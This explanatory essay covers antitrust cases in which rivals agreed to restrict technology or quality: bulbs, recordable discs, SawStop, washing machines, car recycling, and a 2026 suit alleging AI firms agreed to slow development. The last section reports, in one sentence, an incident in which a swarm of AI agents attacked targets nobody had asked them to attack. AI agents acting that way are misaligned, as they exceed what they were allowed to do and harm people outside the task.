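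The Commission's recommendations did not mention lamp life, according to the minister's summary in Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament. The Commission wanted to end the sales quotas, the exclusive dealing and the collective enforcement of shop prices. It was willing to let the manufacturers keep setting common prices, provided the prices were reasonable and the companies shared technical knowledge. The manufacturers had ended their quotas by 1955.

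| Question | American judgment, 1949 | British report, 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a longer life mean less light? | Yes | Yes, so any standard is a compromise |
| Did Phoebus choose 1,000 hours to sell more bulbs? | Not decided | Allegation dismissed |
| Did profit drive any decisions about lamp life? | Yes, for General Electric's torch and Christmas tree bulbs | No such finding |
| May rivals agree on a maximum life? | Not decided | No recommendation against it |

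The Commission returned to the question in 1968, when it reported on the industry again. According to a minister in Hansard (1968), it made no formal recommendation about long-life bulbs but hoped that at least one manufacturer would reconsider selling them to the public. Within about a year, a leading manufacturer had added a long-life bulb to the range it sold in shops, according to Hansard (1969).

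That suggests a manufacturer saw some demand for bulbs that the old limit ruled out. It doesn't prove that most buyers wanted longer-lasting bulbs, and on the figures above, many of them would have paid more for their light with such bulbs. The 1,000-hour bulb may well have been the best choice for an ordinary living room. If so, it could have won most of the market without fines, and their main effect was to protect sellers from a rival who wanted to sell longer-lasting bulbs.

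## Two American private suits over technology kept off the market

Philips, once a leading member of the light-bulb cartel, was accused in the 2000s of agreeing with Sony to keep a rival method of making recordable discs off the market. In a separate case, the inventor of a safer table saw accused most of the saw industry of agreeing not to use his device. Philips and the saw makers won, but neither court held that such agreements are generally legal. Philips's opponent lost partly because it couldn't show that the unused technology would have been viable, and the inventor lost because he sued too late.

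### The recordable disc and its unused rival

A recorder writing to a blank disc must track its laser's position. In the 1980s, engineers at Philips and Sony looked for a way to build position codes into the disc's spiral groove. Philips proposed an analog method, which varied the frequency of the groove. One of Sony's proposals was a digital method, for which it later obtained what lawyers call the Lagadec patent.

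Engineers from Philips and Sony agreed that Philips's method was simple and worked well. They adopted it in the Orange Book, the standard that ensures recordable and rewritable CDs from any manufacturer work in any drive. Philips then licensed both companies' patents, along with those of several others, as a package. The package included Sony's unused patent because part of that patent might have covered the standard. Manufacturers could use the licensed patents only to make Orange Book discs.

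The royalties were half to two thirds of the price manufacturers charged for a disc. Princo, a disc maker, took a licence in the late 1990s and soon stopped paying. Philips asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports that infringe American patents, to keep Princo's discs out of the country.

Princo replied that Philips had committed patent misuse, meaning that it had used its patents to gain more power than they legally gave it. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Circuit Issues Major Opinion on Patent Misuse Doctrine In Princo Corp* (2010) explains that a finding of misuse makes the patents unenforceable, so even a company that has infringed them escapes liability.

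By 2010, only one of Princo's several accusations of misuse was left. Princo alleged that Philips and Sony had agreed not to license Sony's digital method to anyone who wanted to make a competing kind of disc. The best evidence was a 1993 letter in which the two companies confirmed they would license their patents outside the agreed standards only in exceptional cases.

### Why Philips won

In *Princo Corporation v. ITC* (2010), ten judges of the Federal Circuit, the national appeals court for patent cases, considered the dispute together, and eight sided with Philips. Those eight did not decide whether Philips and Sony had made the alleged agreement, because they thought Philips should win even if the two companies had made it.

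Six judges held that the agreement could not be patent misuse. In a typical misuse case from 1942, a company with a patent on a machine for salting canned food required customers to buy its salt tablets too. The company was using its patent to control sales of a product the patent didn't cover. The alleged agreement between Philips and Sony put no such condition on Philips's patents. It restricted what Sony could do with a different patent, which Philips had never tried to enforce against Princo.

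The six judges acknowledged that the agreement might still violate antitrust law. Princo could have sued for treble damages under the Sherman Act, but it had used the agreement only as a defence. The judges therefore decided whether Philips could enforce its patents, not whether the agreement violated the Sherman Act.

All eight judges who sided with Philips agreed that Princo had not proved any harm to competition. They saw the agreement as part of a genuine joint venture. Companies that develop a product together often promise not to compete against it, since otherwise one partner could use what it learned to undercut the other. The judges therefore applied the rule of reason and did not presume that the agreement was harmful.

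Under that test, Princo had to show a "reasonable probability" that Sony's method would have become a competitive force if it had been available. The judges didn't say how high the probability had to be, but a "speculative possibility" was not enough. The trade agency had found the method prone to errors, and an expert for Philips had testified that basic physics showed it wouldn't work well. Princo also had no evidence that Sony would have entered the market with the method, or that any manufacturer had ever asked for a licence to make a different kind of disc.

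The lack of requests is weak evidence that nobody wanted the method. Philips's licences already barred manufacturers from using Sony's patent for other discs, so any manufacturer that expected a refusal had little reason to ask. The expert testimony was stronger evidence, because the engineers had rejected the method for technical reasons years before the 1993 letter.

Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Limits Patent Misuse in Princo* describes the discussion of competitive harm as "technically dicta" (remarks that later courts need not follow) but likely to matter. The dicta label is debatable because the majority gave the lack of harm as a separate reason for its decision, and two of the eight judges relied on that reason alone.

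Those two judges also pointed out that a patent owner may refuse to license its invention to anyone, which is a difficulty for any antitrust claim over a shelved patent. Sony could presumably have given Philips an exclusive licence to the digital method, and Philips could then have left it unused. The dissent answered that the law gives this freedom to a single owner, not to competitors who agree to keep a technology from everyone else.

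### The case for protecting unproven technology

Judge Timothy Dyk, joined by one colleague, argued in dissent that an agreement to suppress a potential rival technology is harmful enough that courts should presume it reduces competition. Philips would then have had to justify the agreement, and its lawyer had already told an earlier panel of judges that he could think of no competitive justification. The Federal Trade Commission also filed a brief arguing that Princo shouldn't have to prove that a product based on Sony's method would have succeeded.

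Dyk's main argument was that nobody can reliably predict which early technologies will succeed. He recalled that a British parliamentary committee dismissed Edison's light bulb in 1878 as "unworthy of the attention of practical or scientific men". A rule that protects only proven technologies also gives companies a reason to act before a potential rival has had a chance to prove itself.

He added that even an inferior technology can provide some competition. Suppose the 30-cent disc includes a 20-cent royalty. A manufacturer that could make a less reliable disc at the same cost, but with a 5-cent royalty, could sell it for 15 cents. Some buyers would accept more errors at half the price, and Philips might have to cut its royalty to keep the others.

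The dissent also doubted that the joint venture needed the agreement. It noted that Philips and Sony had rejected the digital method in 1987, six years before their letter, and so had not needed the letter to choose a standard. The majority replied that a venture still needs its partners' support after launching a product, and that Sony would undermine the venture as much by licensing a competitor as by competing itself.

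The disagreement matters most for technologies that would probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. Suppose a shelved technology has a one-in-five chance of working and would save buyers $100 million if it did. The agreement to shelve it costs buyers $20 million on average, but a court may well dismiss a one-in-five chance as speculative. If companies shelved five such technologies in separate agreements, buyers would lose $100 million on average, and the companies might escape liability for all five.

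Engineers reject most ideas for good reasons, and companies can't set a standard without rejecting something. If every discarded idea could support a lawsuit, companies would be reluctant to set standards together. But they can choose one technology for a standard without agreeing that nobody may use the alternative elsewhere. It seems reasonable to ask companies to explain such an agreement, especially since they usually know much more about the unused technology than outsiders do.

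Philips might have won under that approach too. Dyk accepted that Philips might have a good defence if it proved that Sony's method could never become commercially viable. He thought Philips had not proved this, because its witness had called the technical problems difficult but had not said they were impossible to overcome.

### The saw that stops when it touches a finger

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a safety device for table saws. It detects when a person touches the spinning blade, then stops the blade and pulls it down, so the user gets a small nick instead of a serious injury. Gass founded a company, SawStop, and showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000. He hoped to license the device to the big manufacturers for about 8% of their saws' wholesale price.

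Several manufacturers tested the device with good results and began negotiating. In January 2002 Ryobi agreed to pay a 3% royalty, rising later to between 5% and 8%. SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity in the contract, and Ryobi stopped replying. Black & Decker offered 1% if SawStop accepted liability for various risks. By June 2002 all the negotiations had collapsed.

SawStop alleged that the manufacturers met in October 2001, during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute. According to the complaint, they agreed that either all of them would adopt the device or none would, and then decided that none would. SawStop said they also agreed to keep their discussions secret.

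Their alleged motive was fear of lawsuits from injured customers. People hurt by a product in the United States can sue its maker for an unsafe design, and their case is stronger if a safer design was practical. Manufacturers could argue that the device wasn't viable as long as none of them sold saws with it, but if one big manufacturer did, people injured by other saws could use this as evidence that it was.

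Suppose the first company to adopt the device gains 3, while each company that leaves it out then loses 5 in lawsuits. If none adopts it, each gets 0. If all adopt it, nobody wins customers from the others, and each loses 2 to royalties and lawsuits over its older saws. Each company is better off adopting the device whether its rivals do (−2 rather than −5) or don't (3 rather than 0). Without an agreement, they all adopt it and each loses 2, so they have a reason to agree not to adopt it.

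Each manufacturer also had reasons to refuse on its own. The device would raise costs, was untested in the marketplace, and did not prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user. SawStop itself estimated that manufacturers might need until 2008 to fit the device to all their saws.

### Which claims survived

SawStop sued nearly two dozen companies in February 2014, and a trial judge in Virginia dismissed the whole case. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, revived one claim against some of the manufacturers.

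| What SawStop alleged | Result in 2015 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers jointly refused to license or use the device | Revived | SawStop described a specific meeting, its participants and their motive |
| Manufacturers voted together against a safety standard requiring the device | Dismissed | Companies may vote the same way for their own reasons |
| Manufacturers promoted other safety standards to burden SawStop | Dismissed | SawStop showed no improper pressure, and any costs fell on every saw maker |

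The dismissed claims concerned Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that sets safety standards. SawStop had asked it in December 2002 to require the device on all table saws. The judges were reluctant to let companies sue whenever such an organisation rejects their proposals, because courts would end up reviewing technical decisions. They also noted that Underwriters Laboratories' refusal didn't keep SawStop off the market. SawStop started selling its own saws in 2004.

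The joint refusal claim survived because SawStop gave enough detail to meet the *Twombly* standard. It named the people who attended the meeting and alleged that they had voted. The dealers who sued the German carmakers had inferred a pact on electric cars mainly from weak investment. The manufacturers objected that some of them had kept negotiating with SawStop after the meeting, but the majority replied that companies trying to hide a boycott might well give different excuses at different times.

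Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented from this part of the ruling. Because the manufacturers had responded differently, he thought each had most likely decided independently not to buy an expensive and unproven technology. He warned that the ruling would encourage inventors of unwanted products to sue the companies that turned them down, and that even innocent companies might settle to avoid the cost of handing over their documents.

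Wilkinson's concern is reasonable, because a disappointed inventor can easily mistake a lack of interest for a conspiracy. But SawStop had alleged more than a lack of interest, and at this stage the judges had to assume that the meeting happened as SawStop described it. Wilkinson's argument that the companies had good independent reasons to refuse would have been stronger at trial.

The Fourth Circuit also left open whether SawStop had to show harm to competition, because the manufacturers had barely argued the question. It said the alleged pact came close to a "paradigmatic boycott", a type of agreement that courts sometimes condemn per se.

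### How the SawStop case ended

In April 2016, the manufacturers Hitachi and Makita each agreed with SawStop to end the litigation between them, according to Law360's *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. et al*. Black & Decker, Bosch, and Ryobi and its affiliates continued to litigate. Reinhart, a law firm that defended some of them, put the claim at $200 million before trebling, so they risked having to pay $600 million.

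The evidence was less clear than the complaint. According to the Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), the trade association's members voted in 2001 to share their test data and develop a rival finger-sensing technology together. In December 2003 the Justice Department published a notice of a joint venture for this purpose. Such a venture could have produced a safer saw sooner or given the companies an excuse to wait. SawStop called it a smokescreen and said it produced nothing.

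No court decided which description was right, because the claim was too old. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring an antitrust suit. SawStop had lost its potential licences by June 2002 but did not sue until February 2014. It argued that the manufacturers had hidden their pact and that it learned of the pact only on 25 February 2010, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about the vote in a customer's injury case. Counting from that date, SawStop had sued five days before the deadline.

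The judges unanimously disagreed, because SawStop had been alleging collusion for years. Its vice president read the joint venture notice in 2003 and became suspicious. In 2004 Gass told The Oregonian newspaper that saw makers were colluding to suppress his device. In 2006 he asked Quinn Emanuel, which later helped defend the German carmakers, whether he had an antitrust case. The firm replied that he might well have a good claim, but warned him about the time limit. He repeated the accusation of collusion under oath in 2008.

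The judges concluded that SawStop knew enough to sue by 2003 at the latest, so its deadline to sue passed no later than 2007. They also found that even if it had not known enough, it had failed to investigate its suspicions diligently (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018).

The outcome shows that if the victim of a secret agreement sues on suspicion, a judge may dismiss the case for lack of detail, but if it waits for a witness, it may run out of time. SawStop had less excuse for waiting than a plaintiff would have today, because complaints needed less detail before the Supreme Court decided *Twombly* in 2007, and most of SawStop's time to sue had passed by then.

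### Proving what would have happened

Princo had a letter between the companies, and the judges were willing to assume that it amounted to an agreement. But it was hard to show what would have happened without that agreement, because nobody had ever made a disc with Sony's method. SawStop, by contrast, had a working product but would have had more trouble than Princo proving what the manufacturers had agreed.

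| | Princo | SawStop |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of an agreement | A 1993 letter | Testimony about a 2001 vote |
| Did a court decide whether there was an unlawful agreement? | No | No |
| Evidence that the technology worked | Little, and experts doubted it | Manufacturers' tests, and saws on sale from 2004 |
| Did a court decide whether the agreement harmed competition? | Yes, it found no proven harm | No |

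Even with a working product, SawStop would have had to show that at least one big manufacturer would have bought a licence without the alleged pact. Ryobi's agreement to pay 3% is good evidence that Ryobi would have. SawStop's own sales, which made up less than 1% of the American market, are harder to interpret. They might mean that few buyers wanted the device, or that a new company couldn't reach many buyers without a big manufacturer's factories and dealers.

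A successful agreement to hold back a technology can also create evidence that the technology was worthless. If every big manufacturer refuses a safety device, its lack of customers makes it look impractical. A lawyer for Black & Decker allegedly said that a couple of years without adoption of SawStop's technology would reduce the industry's exposure to injury lawsuits. Courts should therefore give little weight to a lack of customers if the alleged agreement could explain it.

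Whether anyone sues also depends on who owns the unused technology. Gass had a strong reason to sue because he had lost royalties, and he could estimate how much. Sony owned the digital disc method but was a party to the alleged agreement, and it received 36% of the royalties from rewritable discs. People who might have bought a cheaper disc would have struggled to show what they had lost. If Princo had kept paying its royalties, the agreement might never have come before a court.

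## Two European comparisons: washing machines in 2000 and car recycling in 2025

European competition law allows some agreements about product quality. In the late 1990s washing-machine makers agreed to stop selling their least efficient models, and the European Commission allowed the agreement. In 2025 the Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined carmakers who had agreed, among other things, not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required.

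### The washing-machine agreement

Manufacturers with about 90% of the European market, including Electrolux, Bosch-Siemens and Whirlpool, signed their agreement in September 1997 through the trade association CECED. EU energy labels graded washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The manufacturers agreed to stop producing and importing grades E to G after 1997 and grade D after 1999, apart from certain types such as very small machines. They also promised to work towards average energy use of 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry by the end of 2000.

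At the time, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt an agreement in advance, and CECED did so. The Commission explains its reasoning in *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of the exemption. The date in that title must be a misprint, because the text cites a regulation from June 1999. The EESC (2004), an EU advisory committee, gives the date as 24 January 2000.

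The Commission first found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Energy use affected people's bills and featured in advertising, so it influenced which machine they bought. Buyers would lose the choice of machines graded D to G, which made up only 10% to 11% of sales in 1997 but 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995.

The agreement also affected manufacturers unequally. Some made almost nothing below grade C, and they could now be sure that the other signatories would stop selling cheaper, less efficient machines. This assurance was valuable in a stagnant market where most households already owned a washing machine. For some large manufacturers, grades D to G made up more than a third of sales. Upgrading one of these machines to grade C cost between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average price, so these manufacturers' prices would probably move closer to their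 competitors'.

The Commission did not object to the industry average, because no manufacturer had its own quota. A few months later it approved a collective target under which about twenty makers of electric motors planned to halve their sales of inefficient motors by 2003. It decided that their agreement did not restrict competition at all, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors to reduce sales* (2000). A collective target can let each company decide how much to contribute, which a ban on particular grades does not.

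### The four conditions for an exemption

A restrictive agreement is still lawful in Europe if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3), which was numbered 81(3) at the time of the washing-machine decision. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The European Commission found that the washing-machine agreement met all four conditions.

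The Commission relied on energy savings as evidence of technical and economic progress. The agreement was meant to make new machines use at least 15% to 20% less energy than 1994 models. CECED estimated that by 2015 Europe's washing machines would use 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity a year. They had used 38 terawatt-hours in 1995. Average consumption had fallen by 40% between 1978 and 1994 without any agreement. At that pace, another 20% reduction would have taken eight years, but the Commission expected the agreement to achieve it in four.

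The eight-year figure is the weakest part of this argument. It comes from extending a trend that predates EU energy labels for washing machines. The labels gave buyers a new way to compare machines, so competition might have produced the same improvement in less than eight years.

To assess the consumers' share of the benefits, the Commission calculated that lower electricity bills would repay the higher purchase price within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often people used their machines and what they paid for power. Machines lasted 12 years on average, so even a buyer who needed 40 months to break even would save about 3.6 times the extra cost on electricity over the machine's life, ignoring interest. But the manufacturers estimated that an average of 0.23 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, slightly stricter than their target, would raise prices by 1% to 2% in northern Europe and by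 8% to 14% in southern Europe and the United Kingdom.

The Commission also counted the benefit of cleaner air. The first three columns below give the estimates it used, and the last multiplies them.

| Pollutant | Expected reduction by 2010 | Cost per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
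| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |
| Total | | | €230–363 million |

The Commission estimated, on what it called reasonable assumptions, that the benefit to society was more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It added that this benefit would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

Although efficient machines save people a lot of money, the Commission accepted that the manufacturers' ban on inefficient ones was indispensable. It first considered three less restrictive options. With only an industry-wide average target, big retailers could have kept ordering inefficient machines from any manufacturer willing to make them. Information campaigns would have achieved less, because buyers ignore the cost of the pollution they cause. The EU's ecolabel rewarded the best machines but left inefficient ones on the market.

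This reasoning explains why buyers might ignore pollution, but not why they would pass up savings on their own bills. Perhaps they cared more about the price in the shop, or used their machines too little to benefit much. In the second case, the ban would have made some of them worse off.

The last condition, that competition must remain, was easier to meet. About 90% of the market was already outside the ban, every manufacturer had access to the technology for grades A to C, and the main retailers said that price, brand and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy use. Companies that had not signed the agreement could still sell inefficient machines, although the signatories' market share had grown to 95%.

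The exemption lasted until the end of 2001. By then manufacturers had made similar agreements for dishwashers and electric water heaters, which the European Commission (2001) had also examined. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, instead of asking for an exemption in advance.

### Benefits to people who are not buyers

The Commission's remark that society's gains would have been enough on their own is the most generous part of the washing-machine decision. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are stricter. Companies can count "collective benefits", which reach people whether or not they buy the product, only if the buyers the agreement harms are among the people who benefit or largely overlap with them. Those buyers' share of all the benefits must also make up for the harm to them.

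In one example from the guidelines, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainably grown cotton may benefit little from the water saved where the cotton grows. An agreement on cotton could therefore do a lot of good and still fail, unless the buyers gain in some other way, such as by valuing the sustainable product itself.

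Suppose washing-machine buyers had saved nothing on electricity. If the benefit to society was seven times their extra cost, they would have needed a seventh of it to break even. About 60% of the value in the table comes from carbon dioxide, which affects the whole world, and Europeans are much less than a seventh of the world's population. Sulphur dioxide accounts for roughly 30% of the value and mostly harms people in the region that emits it. If the Commission's total had the same mix, the sulphur dioxide benefit alone was worth about twice the extra cost, so buyers would have needed around half of it to break even.

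They might well have got it. Between 77% and 96% of households owned a washing machine, depending on the country, so the buyers and the people breathing the air were largely the same. The agreement would probably pass today without this calculation, because most buyers would recover their money through lower bills.

Britain is more generous towards agreements that address climate change. When the CMA assesses one under its guidance on green agreements, it counts the benefits to all British consumers, including those who never buy the product.

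### The 2025 recycling decisions

EU law has long required carmakers to take back worthless old cars for free. It also required new models to be at least 85% recyclable and 95% recoverable, a broader measure that also counts material burned for energy. On 1 April 2025, two authorities fined carmakers for colluding over how they dealt with these rules.

The European Commission fined 15 manufacturers and their trade association, ACEA, about €458 million. According to the German broadcaster DW, Volkswagen received the largest fine, €127 million, followed by Renault and Nissan with €81.5 million. Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine of about €35 million by reporting the cartel. It had also reported the cartel in the AdBlue case, under its old name, Daimler. In Britain, where Mercedes-Benz also had immunity, ten manufacturers and two trade bodies agreed to pay £77,688,917, according to the CMA's *Car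 industry settles competition law case*.

Part of the case was ordinary price fixing by buyers. From 2004 to 2018, carmakers agreed not to pay a fee for each old car to the companies that dismantled them or to the intermediaries that organised the work. Scrap metal and used parts often made dismantling profitable without a fee, but less so when metal prices fell. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) accepts that the market price might have been zero anyway, or that dismantlers might have paid the carmakers, but the carmakers still broke the law by fixing the price together. This would have been illegal even if recycling technology had never changed, so it does not support the theory that rivals can harm competition by limiting technical development.

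The advertising agreement is much more relevant. From May 2002 the manufacturers agreed not to advertise that their cars exceeded the legal minimums for recyclability and recoverability. In June 2007 they put this in writing in the "ELV Charta" (ELV means end-of-life vehicle) and extended it to advertising the percentage or mass of recycled material in new cars. Renault, which had promoted its use of recycled material, kept the right to continue. In 2010 the carmakers decided not to have ACEA formally approve the document, since this "may create problems in the context of antitrust considerations".

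The carmakers tried to keep to the ceiling. Notes of a meeting attended by an Opel representative include advice that producers with figures above the targets should recalculate them until they were close to 85% and 95%. In 2007, when one of Mitsubishi's importers needed a recyclability figure to win a customer, a Mitsubishi employee asked whether the importer wanted to hear 85.1% or something much higher, such as 95%, and warned that disclosing the real maximum would make the "gentleman's agreement" meaningless. When Nissan advertised its electric Leaf as 99% recyclable in 2011, rivals pressed it to withdraw the claim.

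Some employees involved had a reasonable point about accuracy. Almost any car is recyclable in theory, and the percentage depends on whether the calculation assumes technology that few recyclers have. Nissan's figure seems to have used a Japanese definition. But the carmakers could have dealt with this by agreeing on a calculation method and letting each company publish its result. The CMA also found that most messages about the Leaf complained that Nissan had broken the understanding, rather than that the number was wrong.

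At a meeting in November 2005, the carmakers also discussed the risk that if one manufacturer publicized excellent figures, the authorities might impose stricter targets on all of them. American carmakers allegedly had the same fear about smog devices in the 1950s. The fear was realistic, but hiding good results from regulators does not benefit buyers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026) did tighten the rules, replacing both of the directives involved with new requirements for designing cars that are easier to reuse and recycle.

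### How far the recycling case supports the theory

The CMA classified the advertising agreement as a restriction by object and made no finding about its effects. It thought the agreement might have weakened carmakers' incentives to invest in recyclable cars and use more recycled material. Some carmakers submitted evidence that they had innovated anyway, but the CMA did not assess it because it did not need to prove effects.

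The CMA cited the 2021 emissions decision in support, but acknowledged that in this case it had not found a restriction on the cars themselves. Each company could still build a car that was 95% recyclable and use as much recycled plastic as it liked, but it couldn't tell customers about either.

That can be enough to stop an improvement. Take the earlier example of an upgrade that costs 3 and wins 4 of profit from a rival. If an advertising ban halves the number of customers who notice the upgrade, the upgrade wins only 2 and the firm no longer makes it. The upgrade stays worthwhile only if the firm keeps more than three quarters of the customers it would otherwise have won. The effect of the carmakers' agreement therefore depends on how many buyers cared about recycling. The CMA found evidence that some did, particularly companies and cities buying fleets, but it didn't try to count them.

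About £61.9 million of the British fines, or 80% of the total, was for the advertising agreement, and £15.8 million was for the refusal to pay dismantlers. The CMA did not say that the advertising agreement was the worse offence. Fines depend partly on a company's turnover in the market concerned, and selling new cars is a far bigger business than recycling old ones.

The European fines are harder to divide because, according to the trade publication Auto Recycling World, the Commission treated all the conduct as one infringement lasting from 2002 to 2017. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, did stress the environmental side, objecting in EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* to cartels that suppress demand for greener products.

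### Removing the worst products and preventing the best

Both the washing-machine ban and the carmakers' agreement to stay silent were restrictions by object, so an agreement does not escape Article 101(1) just because it raises quality. The two cases differ at the next step, under the four conditions for exemption in Article 101(3).

An agreed minimum, like the German carmakers' joint specifications for parts, still lets each company do better, and the companies can point to products that will improve because of it. The Commission expected the washing-machine agreement to encourage research into machines better than grade A, although it thought such improvements were unlikely in the medium term. Companies that agree on a maximum need to find some other benefit, give buyers a share of it, and show that they could not have achieved it in a less restrictive way. The carmakers gave the CMA no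 evidence that they met any of the conditions.

The distinction is less useful for products with several qualities, since the worst product on one measure can be the best on another.

| Agreement | The worst products it removed | The best products it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machines | Those that used the most electricity | Those that were cheapest to buy |
| 1,000-hour light bulbs | Those that gave the least light per watt | Those that lasted longest |
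| Small AdBlue tanks | Cars that lost the most space to the tank | Cars that went furthest between refills or cleaned their exhaust best |

The light-bulb cartel could have described its limit on lamp life as a minimum efficiency standard. The Commission would presumably have asked why buyers couldn't choose for themselves, but it could have asked the same about washing machines. Its best justification for the washing machine agreement was that inefficient machines harm people other than their owners, and long-lasting bulbs also wasted electricity. The four conditions help because they require evidence of who gains and by how much, however the companies describe their agreement.

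A minimum efficiency standard also acts as a maximum if it is set close to the best that manufacturers can achieve. Under the washing-machine agreement, manufacturers could still compete across grades A, B and C. If they had banned everything below A, a grade they could hardly have improved on for some years, all their machines would have used about the same amount of energy, and competition over efficiency would mostly have stopped, at least for a while.

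A product can also get better for its buyer and worse for everyone else. Suppose carmakers agreed that none of their cars would go faster than 130 kilometres per hour. The agreement would remove the fastest cars, which some buyers consider the best, and make the roads safer for other people. Under the Commission's reasoning about washing machines, the lives saved might have justified the agreement even if drivers gained nothing. Under the 2023 guidelines, the drivers' own share of the benefits would have to make up for the speed they lost. It could, because the roads would be safer for drivers too. But the carmakers would also have to explain why they needed a private agreement when a government could impose the same limit on every manufacturer, including any that refused to sign.

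## The 2026 lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to improve these products more slowly than they would have under competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in detail. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are users in Florida and California. They sued in the Northern District of California, the federal court that dismissed the German carmaker cases in 2020.

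The plaintiffs object to competitors setting the pace of AI development among themselves, not to limits that a government imposes. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

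### What the executives said

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", where "the frontier" means the most advanced AI systems. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises his reasons. AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time could not do such things.

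Amodei wanted the industry to cooperate on slowing down and saw that antitrust law might be an obstacle. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled talks between the companies. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Here he was asking for permission to talk, which is less than permission to agree on a limit.

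The heads of the other three companies responded the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement.

Two days later Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". This remark is central to the lawsuit. Altman said OpenAI would not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could reasonably mean either tests and audits or slower training. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, understood Altman to mean that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and reported Altman's comment that pacing is not stopping.

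On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him on safety but not on slowing down. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies had also discussed creating a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared.

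### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in it.

Rivals can form an agreement without a contract or a secret meeting, but each has to commit to a common plan. Sharing Amodei's opinion that AI is advancing too fast would not commit Musk to slowing SpaceXAI's training of models. To join an agreement, Musk would have to accept some limit on SpaceXAI, expecting the others to accept one too. The evidence of such a commitment differs by company.

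| Company | Public statements | Part in the earlier talks, according to Lehane |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed that the industry cooperate to slow down | Took part |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed, promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and would not wait for an exemption | Took part |
| Google | Hassabis agreed | Took part |
| SpaceXAI | Musk agreed | Not mentioned |

Altman's promise about evaluators comes closest to an acceptance, because he was responding to a rival's commitment with a matching one. But the promise concerns who inspects the models, not how quickly they improve. The public statements about pace are vaguer, so the plaintiffs' clearest evidence of a commitment is about something that may not have harmed subscribers. The promise would help the plaintiffs more if the evaluators could delay a release.

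The talks gave three of the companies an opportunity to agree on pace, but courts don't infer a conspiracy from opportunity alone. According to a commentary on the lawsuit published by Hetzscholdt (2026), the complaint alleges that a working group had existed since July. ChatGPT wrote the commentary, so this detail needs to be checked against the complaint. If there was such a group, its agendas and notes would be much better evidence than the essay, but the plaintiffs would first have to get past a motion to dismiss.

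The airlines that Lehane mentioned also provide a less favorable precedent. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers go ahead with a suit alleging that American, Delta, Southwest and United had conspired to limit the number of seats they flew. The evidence included airline executives' public praise of "capacity discipline", so public statements can help support a claim of conspiracy. But the passengers could point to several years in which the airlines had held back capacity, whereas the AI subscribers sued six days after the essay.

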